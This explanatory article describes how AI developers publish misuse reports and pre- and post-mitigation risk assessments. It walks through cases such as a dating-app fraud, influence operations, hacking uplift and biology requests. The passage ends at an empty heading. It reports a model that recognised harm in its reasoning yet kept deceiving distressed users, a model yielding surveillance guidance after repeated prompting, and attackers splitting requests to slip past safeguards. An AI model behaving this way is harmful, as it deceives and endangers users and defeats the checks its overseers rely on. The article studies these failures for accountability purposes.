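# How AI developers publish misuse cases and risk assessments of models without safeguards

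## What the two kinds of disclosure are and where they began

Some companies that build large AI models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, publish two kinds of information about harmful uses of those models. The first describes attempted misuse, such as a fraud or hacking campaign that the company caught on its own service. The second estimates the harm a model could enable if its safeguards failed, based on tests of the model without them. Both practices took shape in 2024, and outsiders now use them to judge how well a company handles risk.

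Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. The studio used Anthropic's model, Claude, to build the apps and then to play most of the people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 invented personas talking with at least 25,000 people. Users who ran out of messages bought more with in-app coins. For live video calls and other things Claude could not do, the studio hired real people, about one for every three personas, and mixed them into the same feed. Anthropic banned the accounts, passed details to Apple, Google and other AI companies, and published the apps' names and web domains.

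The other kind of disclosure reports tests of models without safeguards. SecureBio, an outside group that assesses AI models for biological risk, received OpenAI's flagship model GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, three weeks before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several variants of the same underlying model. Some had every safeguard of the finished product. In others, OpenAI had turned off the classifiers, the separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous biology, leaving only the model's own training as a safeguard. One unreleased "railfree" variant had neither protection. SecureBio found the model highly capable, but not a great advance on its predecessors. It also found that, with the classifiers off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help in getting around biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied a new variant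 that refused all of them. The variants with full safeguards had refused throughout, so a tester who saw only those would have missed the problem.

That report came from a third party. OpenAI published its own account on release day in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards. This one covers dangerous abilities and safeguards in separate parts.

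The dating apps are a *misuse case*, in which someone deliberately uses, or tries to use, an AI model to cause harm. The person or group behind it is the *threat actor*, and a developer's public account of such cases is a *misuse report* (the companies often say "threat report"). A *safeguard*, or mitigation, is any measure meant to prevent harm, such as filters, monitoring, limits on access or training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. A *pre-mitigation assessment* estimates the harm a model could enable with its safeguards absent or removed, and a *post-mitigation assessment* estimates the harm it could enable with them in place.

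### Misuse, accidents and misbehaviour

Intent separates misuse from other ways an AI model can cause harm. Suppose a model gives a dangerous dose of a drug. This is an accident if a patient asked in good faith and the model got the number wrong, but misuse if a poisoner asked for a lethal dose. If a pharmacist told the model to check the dose against a table, and the model skipped the check but reported having done it, the model itself misbehaved.

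The chapters of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) roughly separate misuse, accidents and the model's own conduct. Tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, concern misuse. Tests for hallucinations, or invented facts, mostly concern accidents. A chapter on alignment covers the model's own conduct, including whether it obeys restrictions and whether it deceives users about coding work. Anthropic makes a similar distinction. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" after incidents involving models' conduct in cybersecurity tests. It separately judged how much the model could help someone make a weapon.

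A case can involve both misuse and a failed safeguard. In a few of the dating-app conversations that Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its written reasoning but stayed in character, even though some of the users had disclosed serious illness or acute distress. This is still misuse, because the studio designed the deception.

Intent can also be hard to judge. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could serve either peaceful or military ends. Anthropic also counts "illicit distillation", the covert, large-scale copying of a model's abilities by another developer, among its seven areas of harm. The most direct victim of this copying is Anthropic itself, so another company could reasonably leave such cases out of a misuse report.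 This is one reason to be wary of comparing companies' raw counts.

### Abilities, safeguards and the risk that remains

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra protections against certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser protections, and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted. Both have the same underlying ability, but their *residual risk*, the risk that remains after safeguards are applied, can differ because it depends on who has access to the model as well as on what the filters block.

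Developers try to settle in advance how much ability calls for stronger protection. Such a level is a *capability threshold*, and the published policy that contains it is a *safety framework*. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. It has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

- CB-1: the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon.
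- CB-2: the model could stand in for the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

Anthropic judged that the September model had reached CB-1 and fell short of CB-2, and admitted to some uncertainty about this.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has levels named High and Critical. In July 2025, the company decided to treat ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry, which activated the safeguards for that level, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*. By November 2026, OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models High in biology and chemistry and Critical in cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

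A threshold only matters for the dangers a company chooses to test. OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and the 2025 version gives priority to three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The 2025 version favours risks that are, among other things, severe, measurable and new. This focus leaves out 21 of the 24 categories in a well-known catalogue of AI risks from MIT, according to *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025). The paper also interprets the framework as requesting tests, but not strictly requiring them, even in the three priority areas.

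### Why one disclosure needs the other

The dating-app fraud shows what a pre-mitigation assessment can miss. Claude kept thousands of people chatting because it could hold a pleasant conversation, an ability no developer would want to remove. The scheme required no knowledge of pathogens or software flaws. Misuse of this kind falls outside the three areas in OpenAI's framework, but misuse reports describe many examples, including scams, propaganda and surveillance. The reports record what people wanted from a model and what they got with its safeguards on, in the cases the company noticed and chose to publish.

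Misuse cases are a poor guide to harm that nobody has yet caused. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026; the hackers in its report used the less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. The company points to the safeguards on its strongest models, though limits on access may also have helped, and some activity may have gone unnoticed. In its system card, Anthropic rates the newest pair as its strongest yet in cybersecurity, but finding no hacking with safeguards on gives little idea of what those models could do for an attacker who got past them. Judging that requires a risk assessment of the models without safeguards.

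*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways an attacker could get past a model's safeguards: jailbreaks, further training through the tools a company sells to its customers, and theft of the model by outsiders or staff. Any of these could give an attacker something close to the unguarded model, so its abilities matter even to people who only ever encounter the guarded one. Bowen and colleagues also caution that testers can never be sure they have drawn out everything a model can do, so test results only approximate the worst case.

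### Where the practices began

AI labs began reporting misuse on 14 February 2024, when OpenAI published *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024). OpenAI worked with Microsoft, whose security staff track more than 300 threat actors and could recognise the computers and accounts that known groups used. The two companies identified five groups, two linked to China and one each to Russia, North Korea and Iran, and OpenAI closed their accounts.

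Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), a companion post published the same day, gives more detail. A group tied to Russian military intelligence asked about satellite communications and radar imaging. The North Korean group looked for experts on the country's nuclear programme and drafted text that was probably for phishing, which means sending messages that trick people into giving up information or access. The Iranian group produced phishing emails, including one to lure prominent feminists to a website it had built. One of the Chinese groups used the model much like a search engine, and the model declined when the group asked for help with code that looked malicious. The other used it for scripts, translations and learning about common hacking tools.

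Microsoft had seen no significant attack that used the models it was watching. OpenAI added that the findings fitted earlier tests by outside security experts, in which GPT-4 gave attackers only "limited, incremental capabilities" beyond existing tools. The first misuse report therefore included both an account of what people had done and an estimate of what the model could do. Later evidence is less reassuring: in Anthropic's September 2026 report, a group with apparent ties to Russian espionage had AI agents watch for security products that detected its malware, then rewrite the malware until those products no longer detected it.

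OpenAI promised in 2024 to keep informing the public about such cases "when warranted", which leaves the choice to the company. That May, OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) reported that the company's services had not significantly enlarged the audience of the propaganda campaigns it had stopped. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which marked the first anniversary of this reporting, described OpenAI as the first AI research lab to publish such reports. Anthropic released three of its own during 2025.

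On the testing side, the landmark is the system card for OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, which was unusual in reporting results from both before and after mitigation. Bowen and colleagues credit it with detailed comparisons of the two, including figures for tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had already used what it called "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 in its weapons tests, but it published no results with the safeguards on and did not say how often a "low-refusal" model still refused. Google tested Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards on. Meta published one sentence about its weapons tests on Llama 3.1, which was too vague to show which version it had tested.

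In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published its *AI Safety Index* (2025), in which a panel of independent experts graded seven AI companies on evidence the institute had collected. OpenAI came second with a C, behind Anthropic with a C+. The institute's reasons for OpenAI's place included that it had "assessed risks on pre-mitigation models" and "regularly disclosed instances of malicious misuse". OpenAI was not alone in these practices. The reviewers also praised Anthropic for testing helpful-only models, which do not refuse harmful requests, and the institute urged Google DeepMind to publish results without guardrails. The institute could not check what the companies told it and had to assume that their official reports were truthful.

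### Who reads them

Governments are one audience, and Nimmo and colleagues name those of the United States and its allies. A misuse report can alert officials to a foreign campaign, while a pre-mitigation assessment can help determine whether a model is safe to release and to whom. Researchers need both kinds of disclosure to test a company's claims about its safeguards.

People who defend computer systems want narrower information. Anthropic's report includes *indicators of compromise*, technical traces such as addresses and domain names that let others detect the same attack. Microsoft sorted the 2024 cases by technique so that they could be added to MITRE ATT&CK and ATLAS, two shared catalogues of attackers' methods. Other companies both read these reports and supply information for them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia discovered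 through a lead from WhatsApp, and OpenAI has since passed further signals to industry partners and the authorities.

Journalists bring the cases to a wider public, usually relying on the company's account. Antoniuk (2026), for example, attributed the findings to OpenAI in the headline, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

Users perhaps have the most direct interest in disclosure and the fewest other ways to find out. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, secretly sent almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days while the customers believed they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi. Some of the requests contained sensitive data, including live passwords and keys. Anthropic does not know whether Moonshot told the customers.

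## How a misuse case is found, investigated and published

Anthropic has a team that investigates misuse of Claude. The company's *Threat Intelligence* page divides the team's work into six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. OpenAI has a similar team, which usually writes up a case under three main headings: the actor (who used the model), the behaviour (what they did with it) and the impact. Many of the published cases are *influence operations*. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines these as deceptive attempts to manipulate public opinion or political outcomes, made by people who hide their identity or intentions.

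### Detection

A case begins with a signal that something is wrong, which can come from software that scans activity on the service, staff who enforce the company's rules, outside partners or published research. Anthropic found seven of the nine influence operations in its September 2026 report through its own detection systems and investigations, and the other two through tips. One tip, from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary company Wagner, led to a Russian speaker in the Central African Republic who was using Claude to produce daily material for a local radio station. The other, from OpenAI, which had noticed a repeat offender on its own platform, led to someone mass-producing political tweets in Kenya.

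Anthropic can notice an influence operation while someone is still using Claude to plan the campaign, choose targets and write the material, whereas a social network usually notices it once the posts are circulating. In several cases, Anthropic banned the accounts before the operation had built an audience. Once the material moves to other platforms, the company has to rely on public research and data from other companies.

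Misuse is harder to detect when people split a harmful project into pieces that look harmless. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian malware developer, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the developer spread the work over smaller sessions. According to Nimmo and colleagues, OpenAI tries to find patterns in a threat actor's behaviour rather than judge single exchanges. That helps only if the company can tell which exchanges belong together. A French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties in spring 2026 worked for a month using only stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use a model. The attacker's requests looked to Anthropic like part of the key owners' ordinary traffic. Nimmo and colleagues also point out that people may use different AI models at different stages of an operation, in which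 case each developer sees only part of it.

### Investigation

Next, investigators read through the activity to establish what the user was doing and how. Users often reveal a lot. The people running three Iranian propaganda operations hid their location with VPNs, which route a connection through another country, and registered with foreign phone numbers. But Anthropic found that they named their institutions and jobs in conversation with Claude, and that their documents carried official footers.

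Investigators also have to work out which accounts and websites belong together. One Claude account was writing for about 70 news sites in some 20 languages, and each site looked like an independent local newsroom. Someone had registered the domains from France within ten weeks, and the sites shared a hosting set-up. On 11 September 2025, they published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. Anthropic traced the network to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency.

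A developer can also compare what its model wrote with what later appeared in public, which outsiders can't do because they don't see the conversations. Anthropic found a post by Sputnik Africa, a Russian state outlet, that matched Claude's text exactly. In February 2025 OpenAI described a Chinese operation that put short comments on X and long Spanish-language articles on Latin American news sites. Ben Nimmo, the principal investigator on OpenAI's team, told reporters that OpenAI could not have connected the comments to the articles without seeing how the operation used AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025).

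The evidence is often weakest on how a conversation affected the outside world. A Turkish company used Claude to build an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia. The platform's dashboard showed engagement in the millions for a senior official's account, but Anthropic could not verify the figures because they came from the company's own software. Anthropic also could not tell how much of the Russian state media's total output had passed through Claude.

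### Attribution

Attribution means naming who is responsible. It involves several questions: where the users are, who they are, and whom they work for. The evidence can be strong on one and weak on another, so a careful report gives a separate degree of confidence for each claim. Anthropic uses the terms high, medium and low confidence. For example:

- **High:** Officials of the United Arab Emirates were behind a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood. A file of standing instructions for Claude named senior officials as the intended readers of the work.
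- **Medium:** A contractor, rather than a government body, ran a system that monitored critics of the Chinese government. In the same case, Anthropic had high confidence that two clusters of accounts belonged to one actor.
- **Low:** A contractor for Chinese state security, rather than the security service itself, tried to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria.

A company can be confident that misuse occurred but unsure who was responsible. In the Syrian case, Anthropic could see the recruitment messages that Claude helped to write, and was unsure only about who employed the person sending them. Sometimes the company names nobody, as when it banned a China-based user who was designing an anti-torpedo system and said it could not attribute the work to a specific entity.

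Hired firms make attribution harder. Anthropic could name LKM Company but could not confirm who its customers were. The sites' coverage tended to favour the Congolese government, but Anthropic found no evidence that any government had directed it. A sophisticated attack, which investigators used to treat as a sign of a well-funded state, has also become a poor clue to who is responsible. Anthropic's report describes lone individuals running campaigns that would recently have required a skilled team.

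### Bans, repairs and publication

In its weapons cases, Anthropic uses "disrupted" to mean that it banned every account it could link to the actor, which it says shut down the whole operation. That claim is too strong for at least one case, in which a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group test-fired one rocket, apparently without success, and by the time of the ban had built simulation tools that work offline and without Claude. A ban also had limited effect in a surveillance case, in which a consultant in Mali used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. The ban stopped the consultant from developing the system further with Claude, but the system was already in place and runs on local AI models.

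People also come back with new accounts. The operator of a fake-news network in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Anthropic expects further attempts and has built detectors based on the operator's habits.

In the strengthening step, the developer uses a case to improve its safeguards. Embarrassing failures are often the most useful evidence. A user with links to Chinese public security asked Claude for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest. Claude refused at first, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". In a related case, it complied over many sessions without any intervention. Anthropic says it is using these failures to develop new safeguards and train its models. It has also launched new classifiers for explosives and weapons development.

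Finally, the company decides whom to tell among governments, other companies and the public. Anthropic says the cases in its September report are the most notable and novel it found, rather than typical ones. A company that chooses which cases to publish also has an interest in how they make it look.

The format of a report also affects what readers learn. A June 2025 report by Nimmo and colleagues has a "Completions" heading for what the model produced. OpenAI's June 2026 report doesn't, so readers have to look for the model's refusals among the descriptions of what users did.

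### The Breakout Scale

Both companies rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories. Nimmo devised it before joining OpenAI. At the time, he was director of investigations at Graphika, a company that studies online networks, according to Brookings, the think tank that published the scale. The scale predates ChatGPT and applies equally to operations that use no AI.

*The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) begins with the difficulty of telling whether propaganda has changed anyone's mind. In May 2016, a Russian group called the Internet Research Agency secretly organised two opposing rallies in Houston, one against an Islamic centre and one in response. Fewer than a dozen anti-Muslim protesters came, along with an estimated 60 counter-protesters, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo at first considered this a Russian success, but outsiders don't know what the aim was, and if it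 was violence, the operation failed. Audience figures don't show whether content persuaded anyone either. News outlets reported that up to 126 million Americans could have seen the agency's content on Facebook, a number that also leaves out every other platform.

Nimmo's solution is to measure how far a message travels, since it can only influence people it reaches. Investigators first identify the *insertion point*, the community where the operation planted its content. They then look for *breakouts*, which occur when people outside the operation carry the content to a new community. Nimmo classified most of the examples below himself. The last two are stages of a single operation, in which Russian military intelligence stole and leaked emails from the Democratic National Committee.

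| Category | How far the content travels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, no breakout | A burst of 15,000 tweets against Polish protesters in 2017, which died out within hours |
| 2 | One platform with a breakout, or several platforms without one | "Spamouflage Dragon", a pro-Chinese network whose posts drew reactions only from its own accounts |
| 3 | Several platforms with several breakouts | The QAnon conspiracy theory before the mainstream press covered it |
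| 4 | Mainstream media report it | A false Iranian story about Qatar and the World Cup, which Reuters briefly carried |
| 5 | A celebrity, politician or other prominent figure amplifies it | WikiLeaks' offer to host the stolen Democratic emails in 2016 |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | The resignation of the committee's chair after the leak |

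A rating describes an operation at one moment and can later rise or fall. It also measures potential rather than actual impact. A politician might repeat a false story in a debate without persuading anyone.

Anthropic's ratings on the scale are not entirely consistent, which matters when comparing ratings across companies or even within a single report. Anthropic put the Malaysian platform in Category Two because its content was on several platforms without evidence of a breakout. It put the Bangladeshi network in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, even though it found no evidence that they had reached a wider audience. By Nimmo's definition, the network should also be in Category Two.

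*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale works for campaigns that need to go viral, but falls short for operations that can succeed without wide exposure. In one case from Anthropic's report, people linked to an exiled Iranian opposition movement had Claude imitate a real activist on Telegram and hold live political conversations with his contacts. They also profiled people inside Iran by city, occupation and arrest history. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two because its public material stayed on the movement's own channels. Readers can learn almost nothing from that rating about the danger to someone who confided in the false activist.

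OpenAI handled a similar difficulty by rating only part of a case. It put the public side of one operation at the low end of Category Two and said there was too little evidence to assess the covert side, which included attempts to manipulate people directly. This leaves readers without a single rating for the whole operation, but it avoids treating unknown harm as small.

### Uplift in speed, scale and depth

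Most hacking makes no attempt to win an audience, so Anthropic judges it by *uplift*, or how much more a person can do with the model than without it. It looks at three aspects: speed, scale and depth. Its cases suggest what each one means:

- **Speed:** Criminals with suspected ties to ShinyHunters, an extortion group, went from one stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.
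- **Scale:** One of them collected 1.8 million Android apps and searched them automatically for passwords and keys left in the code.
- **Depth:** A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates ran automated research on network equipment. In a single month it turned up more than a dozen possible flaws that the makers did not know about.

The comparison with a world without AI is mostly a matter of judgement. Anthropic can see what the attackers did with Claude, but it cannot rerun the attack without Claude, and some of the attackers might have switched to another model. The report also defines uplift in two ways, as a boost in capability and as the additional harm caused. An attacker who uses AI to build an excellent tool but never gets to use it has uplift under the first definition but not the second.

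More automation does not necessarily mean more harm. Anthropic notes that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins it describes. Automation lets an attacker go after more targets with less effort, but the damage still depends on who the targets are and what the attacker takes.

For some of the weapons projects, the company also used Technology Readiness Levels, a standard scale for how close a technology is to working in practice. OpenAI tends to describe uplift in words. In one phishing case, it concluded that the users mainly wanted "incremental efficiency", such as fewer language errors and quicker fixes to code, and saw no evidence that its model had given them abilities beyond well-known public techniques.

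### Two Chinese campaigns with little reach

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned. OpenAI named the first "Data Center Bandwagon". Its users wrote prompts in simplified Chinese and connected through VPNs, because OpenAI does not offer its models in China. They asked for English comments, in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds, complaining that AI data centres were raising household electricity bills. They also asked for comic strips about the prices a power grid operator pays for capacity, based on reporting by a real regional newspaper. Accounts on X that were probably fake posted the results with links to real news.

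The second part of the campaign targeted Chinese people abroad. The models refused the users' requests for inflammatory or personal attacks on Li Ying, a dissident known as "Teacher Li", but helped with other work, such as editing internal reports. One report described how to build credible Facebook personas and keep backup accounts in case Facebook closed some of them.

These documents helped OpenAI conclude that the users were probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company, working for provincial governments. OpenAI did not name the company.

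OpenAI had less evidence on the second cluster, "Tech and Tariffs". Its users asked for cartoons and short comments criticising American tariffs and technology policy, and specified that the cartoons show President Trump and leave out China's leader, Xi Jinping. They used vocabulary typical of China's public security system, and one described the accounts as a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated commenters who flood a platform. OpenAI judged that the users were probably supporting the Chinese Communist Party's interests, but could not establish which institution they belonged to.

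They also asked ChatGPT to design a system for monitoring "key persons" on social media. The model gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but no ideas for collecting it. OpenAI considers this answer limited, but it still gave some help to people planning surveillance.

OpenAI then connected the cluster to a group of X accounts that falsely claimed hackers had compromised their ChatGPT data. None of these accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so the company relied on their public behaviour. Accounts from both groups had quoted the same unrelated tweet within a few hours, and the accounts making the false claims had repeatedly shared the cluster's posts. The accounts quoting the tweet were all new, with few or no followers, and X appeared to have suspended them independently. This evidence makes it likely, but not certain, that the same operator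 ran both groups. An earlier Chinese operation had also shared some of the same images, but OpenAI called this overlap insufficient to establish a connection.

OpenAI put "Tech and Tariffs" in Category One because the activity was on one platform and there was no evidence of a breakout. Most of the posts received little or no visible engagement. OpenAI didn't assign a separate category to "Data Center Bandwagon", but it found no meaningful breakout in that case either.

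OpenAI said it reported the two failed campaigns because they revealed what Chinese operators were trying out. It compared them to earlier campaigns against Western companies in rare earths, another industry China wants to lead. The comparison is plausible, but it rests on similar tactics and timing, and OpenAI has a commercial stake in the argument about data centres. OpenAI also admitted that it didn't know why the operators had chosen American AI to criticise American AI, when China's "cyber special operations" emphasise Chinese models that users can run on their own machines.

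### The first Category Five

Four months later, on 8 October 2026, OpenAI published two cases in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. It rated one of them, a Russian operation called "Dark Clark", Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level since it began reporting. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that few of the campaigns OpenAI tracks rate above Category One or Two.

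The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. In May 2026, according to one report, they posed as education officials in Lima, Peru, and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian news outlet reported that one such event took place. After a Polish outlet covered it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

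That politician's response made this the widest-reaching operation OpenAI had come across. Under Nimmo's definitions, an actual ban would have raised it to Category Six. A single success can therefore decide the rating of a whole operation, even if other parts of it failed.

The operators' reports revealed campaigns that OpenAI might otherwise have missed, but the operators wanted to impress their boss. OpenAI found that they had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with, and warned that their claims "cannot be taken at face value", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). It therefore looked for outside evidence, and found the Peruvian and Polish articles, as well as fact-checks and official denials of other fakes. Johnson reports that Bolivia's government had to deny one of these, an invented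 recording in which a water company employee claimed that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz.

The operation also ran a supposed think tank, the Social Research Center, through an invented woman named Mia Clark. Its staff in Latin America apparently did not know they were working for Russians. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that OpenAI found more than 60 articles published through the centre, many with original research.

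Even with this much material, OpenAI did not name the organisation responsible. The operators had repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology, a successor to Wagner's influence network, and claimed credit for activities that others had linked to Politology, including a false story that the Argentine president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. But the operators may have been taking credit for other people's work, and Lautman notes that OpenAI could not determine whether Politology was behind the operation.

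The second case, "Bogus Bylines", came from Iran. Its operators used ChatGPT to polish articles about the war between the United States and Iran, and pitched them to editors under seven invented names. OpenAI found almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly two million Facebook followers, according to Antoniuk. OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the operation's social media comments Category Two. It thought the operators were probably a firm working for hire, but could not identify them.

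The Category Four rating depends partly on what counts as mainstream media. NPR found that one of the outlets was Daily Kos, a progressive American site, where the invented author had posted in a community section. Anyone can sign up to post there, and staff do not review posts before publication. Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, is a clearer example. It published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors and later took down their pages.

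A high rating on the Breakout Scale is not evidence that the AI was dangerous. Bot Mutiny reports that in most of the Russian campaigns, OpenAI did not see the operators use its models to create the content. The trick on the Peruvian schools required little more than a convincing email. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that the Russians used AI as a shortcut, which helped get them caught. He thought AI was more useful to the Iranians, whose operation had a lower rating, because it helped them write well enough for legitimate outlets to publish them.

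## What published misuse cases can and cannot show

A well-documented misuse case proves that a kind of misuse is possible. The dating-app fraud, for example, showed that one studio could use a model to impersonate thousands of people at once. Such cases reveal much less about how common misuse is, whether it is growing, or which company has more of it, because these also depend on the cases developers missed or decided not to publish.

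### From misuse to published cases

Readers learn of a case only if the developer detects it, investigates it and chooses to publish it. As a formula:

*published cases = misuse attempts × share detected × share of those investigated and published*

Suppose two invented companies are equally good at detecting misuse, but company A publishes far less of what it finds:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
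| Misuse operations | 1,000 | 200 |
| Share detected | 50% | 50% |
| Operations detected | 500 | 100 |
| Share of those investigated and published | 2% | 40% |
| Published cases | 10 | 40 |

Company A has five times as much misuse as Company B, but the published counts make B look four times worse. Readers can't work out the amount of misuse from the published count alone, because many combinations of misuse, detection rate and publication rate would produce the same count. Trends within one company are just as hard to interpret. If A began publishing 4% of the cases it detected instead of 2%, its count would double without any change in misuse.

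A published count is only a minimum. Company A had at least ten operations and may have had many more. A company that publishes nothing could have any amount of misuse.

The published cases are also not a representative sample of misuse, because careless users are easier to catch. In its section on biology, Anthropic notes that users who openly state malicious intent are often unsophisticated, while more capable ones make their requests look like ordinary science. In May 2026, one of its classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity better. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude in regions where the company does not offer it. The platform sent its traffic through a service that keeps no record of conversations. Anthropic banned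 the accounts, but the operator returned within days, and the platform's customers continued to reach Claude through partners that store no data. Anthropic can probably see much less of what those customers do than of what someone does on an ordinary account.

Even the number of misuse attempts depends partly on the developer's safeguards. The same platform sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Strict safeguards can therefore reduce misuse of one company's models and increase misuse of another's. The competitor might then publish more cases even though its own safeguards had not changed.

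The formula is also valid only if every published case is misuse. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in its five biology cases intended any harm. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, said the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). The work was due to take place at a military research institute, which is a good reason to investigate. But some of the five cases may not be misuse if the term requires a deliberate attempt to cause harm.

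### What the largest counts measure

The largest published sample is in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Guru and colleagues chose these accounts from a larger set banned in that period because there was enough detail to compare their activity with MITRE ATT&CK, the shared catalogue of attackers' methods. They summarised each account's activity, identified the techniques and matched them to the catalogue, which gave 13,873 observations.

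Most of these people used Claude to prepare attacks. About 67% developed malware with it, and 65% used it to disguise files or code. Only 6.5% used it for lateral movement, or getting from one computer to others inside a victim's network. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for the threat actor's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Because they added the points rather than multiplying them, an account can score well above zero with no victim, or even without any malicious intent. Their example is a novice who accidentally produces a working exploit that can spread by itself. The score helps identify which accounts deserve attention, but it does not measure how much harm those accounts did.

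The most quotable result is that the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The sample had about one of these riskier accounts for every two low-risk ones in the first half, and about 13 for every ten in the second. For changes in which accounts were sampled to explain the whole rise, the likelihood of a riskier account being included, relative to a low-risk one, would have to increase about two and a half times. That is a large shift, but it is possible. Anthropic expanded its detection of autonomous attacks in the autumn of 2025, and accounts that carry out attacks may also leave more detail to analyse than accounts that only ask for a script.

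"Medium or higher" also sounds more alarming than the underlying scores justify. Verizon, the American telecoms company, used 11 months of the same data in its annual report on data breaches. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Munera, 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of the 793 threat actors in that version were rated high or critical. The rise was therefore almost entirely a move from low to medium.

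In October 2025, Nimmo and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had "disrupted and reported over 40 networks" since February 2024, or about two a month. This count includes only the networks OpenAI chose to publish, so it doesn't show how many others the company shut down.

It makes little sense to compare 40 networks with 832 accounts, because a network might use one account or thousands. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic attributes more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to a single campaign by the Chinese company Alibaba. Adding up different companies' cases can also count the same people twice. Nimmo and colleagues linked an influence operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025 to an actor that OpenAI had reported in 2024 under the name "A2Z".

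Selection effects can also make a company look better than it should. OpenAI estimated in the same report that people use ChatGPT up to three times as often to identify scams as to commit them. But scammers have a reason to hide what they are doing, and people checking a suspicious message do not. OpenAI has probably missed more of the scammers, in which case the true ratio is lower.

The September 2026 report is the richest source of individual cases, but the worst of the three for judging how common any kind of misuse is. Anthropic chose cases that were notable and new, so the number of cases of each kind doesn't measure how often it occurs. The report describes nine influence operations, six weapons projects and five biology cases, but only one scam case, the dating apps. Its 30-day search of adversarial state institutions is more useful for judging frequency because it covered a defined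 group over a fixed period. However, readers don't know how many users the group contained or how many research efforts the search missed.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

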